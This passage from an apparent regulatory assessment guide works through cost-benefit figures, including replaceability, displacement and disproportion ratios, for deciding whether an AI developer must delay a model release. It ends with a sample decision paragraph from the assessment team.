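An assessor should check the replaceability estimate for coding and office work first, even though this work contributes the smallest loss. Lowering replaceability by 0.1 adds £60 million to the three-month loss there, compared with £18 million for biological research and £12 million for cyber defence. At a displacement of 0.2, the developer would be excused if replaceability for coding and office work were below about 0.68.

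Hua's study of the Fable 5 withdrawal gives some support to 0.9 for coding. Before the withdrawal, developers merged about 93 of every 100 pull requests, and the largest drop within the study's 95% interval was 4.3 per 100. If half of the merged work depended on AI, a drop of that size would have left about 91% of AI's contribution. However, the one-half share is a guess, merge rates don't measure how long the work took, and office work needs separate evidence. The assessor should therefore also try lower values, such as 0.8 and 0.7, which would give ratios of 4.1 and 4.8 at a displacement of 0.2.

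The figure of 0.3 for cyber defence is more controversial. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That suggests other models are poor substitutes, although the two efforts may also have differed in other ways. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models and criticises Anthropic for not releasing details.

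The assessor may not need to settle this dispute. At a displacement of 0.2, the ratio is 3.8 if cyber defenders have no substitute and 2.3 if they have a perfect one, so the developer must delay either way. At a displacement of 0.6, the developer must delay only if replaceability for them is at least 0.85.

### The paragraph on file

The record should let a later reader repeat the calculation and see what would change the decision. HSE requires the judgement on gross disproportion to be collective, so the paragraph should come from the assessment team. With the illustrative figures, it could read:

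The team first judged that the model's risk was not intolerable. It then compared release on the planned date with a three-month delay by this developer alone. The developer claimed that a delay would lose users £900 million of benefits. After allowing for substitutes, the team estimates the loss at £216 million, or £132 million if vetted cyber defenders have access. The safety work costs £50 million. The delay lowers the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe by an estimated 1 in 10,000, but other models offset 20% to 60% of that reduction. With early access for all vetted defenders, the sacrifice is 2.3 to 4.6 times the harm averted, below the disproportion factor of 5. On the duty-holder account, the ratio for a full delay is 1.7. The developer has not shown gross disproportion and should delay general release while giving vetted defenders access, provided that excluding them would avert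 less than £16.8 million of further harm. This result depends on the catastrophe estimate. The developer would be excused from delaying if the true reduction, before the offset, were smaller than about 1 in 22,000 with a 20% offset, or 1 in 11,000 with 60%. The team will reassess if another leading developer delays, a comparable model with weak safeguards appears, or the developer asks for more time.
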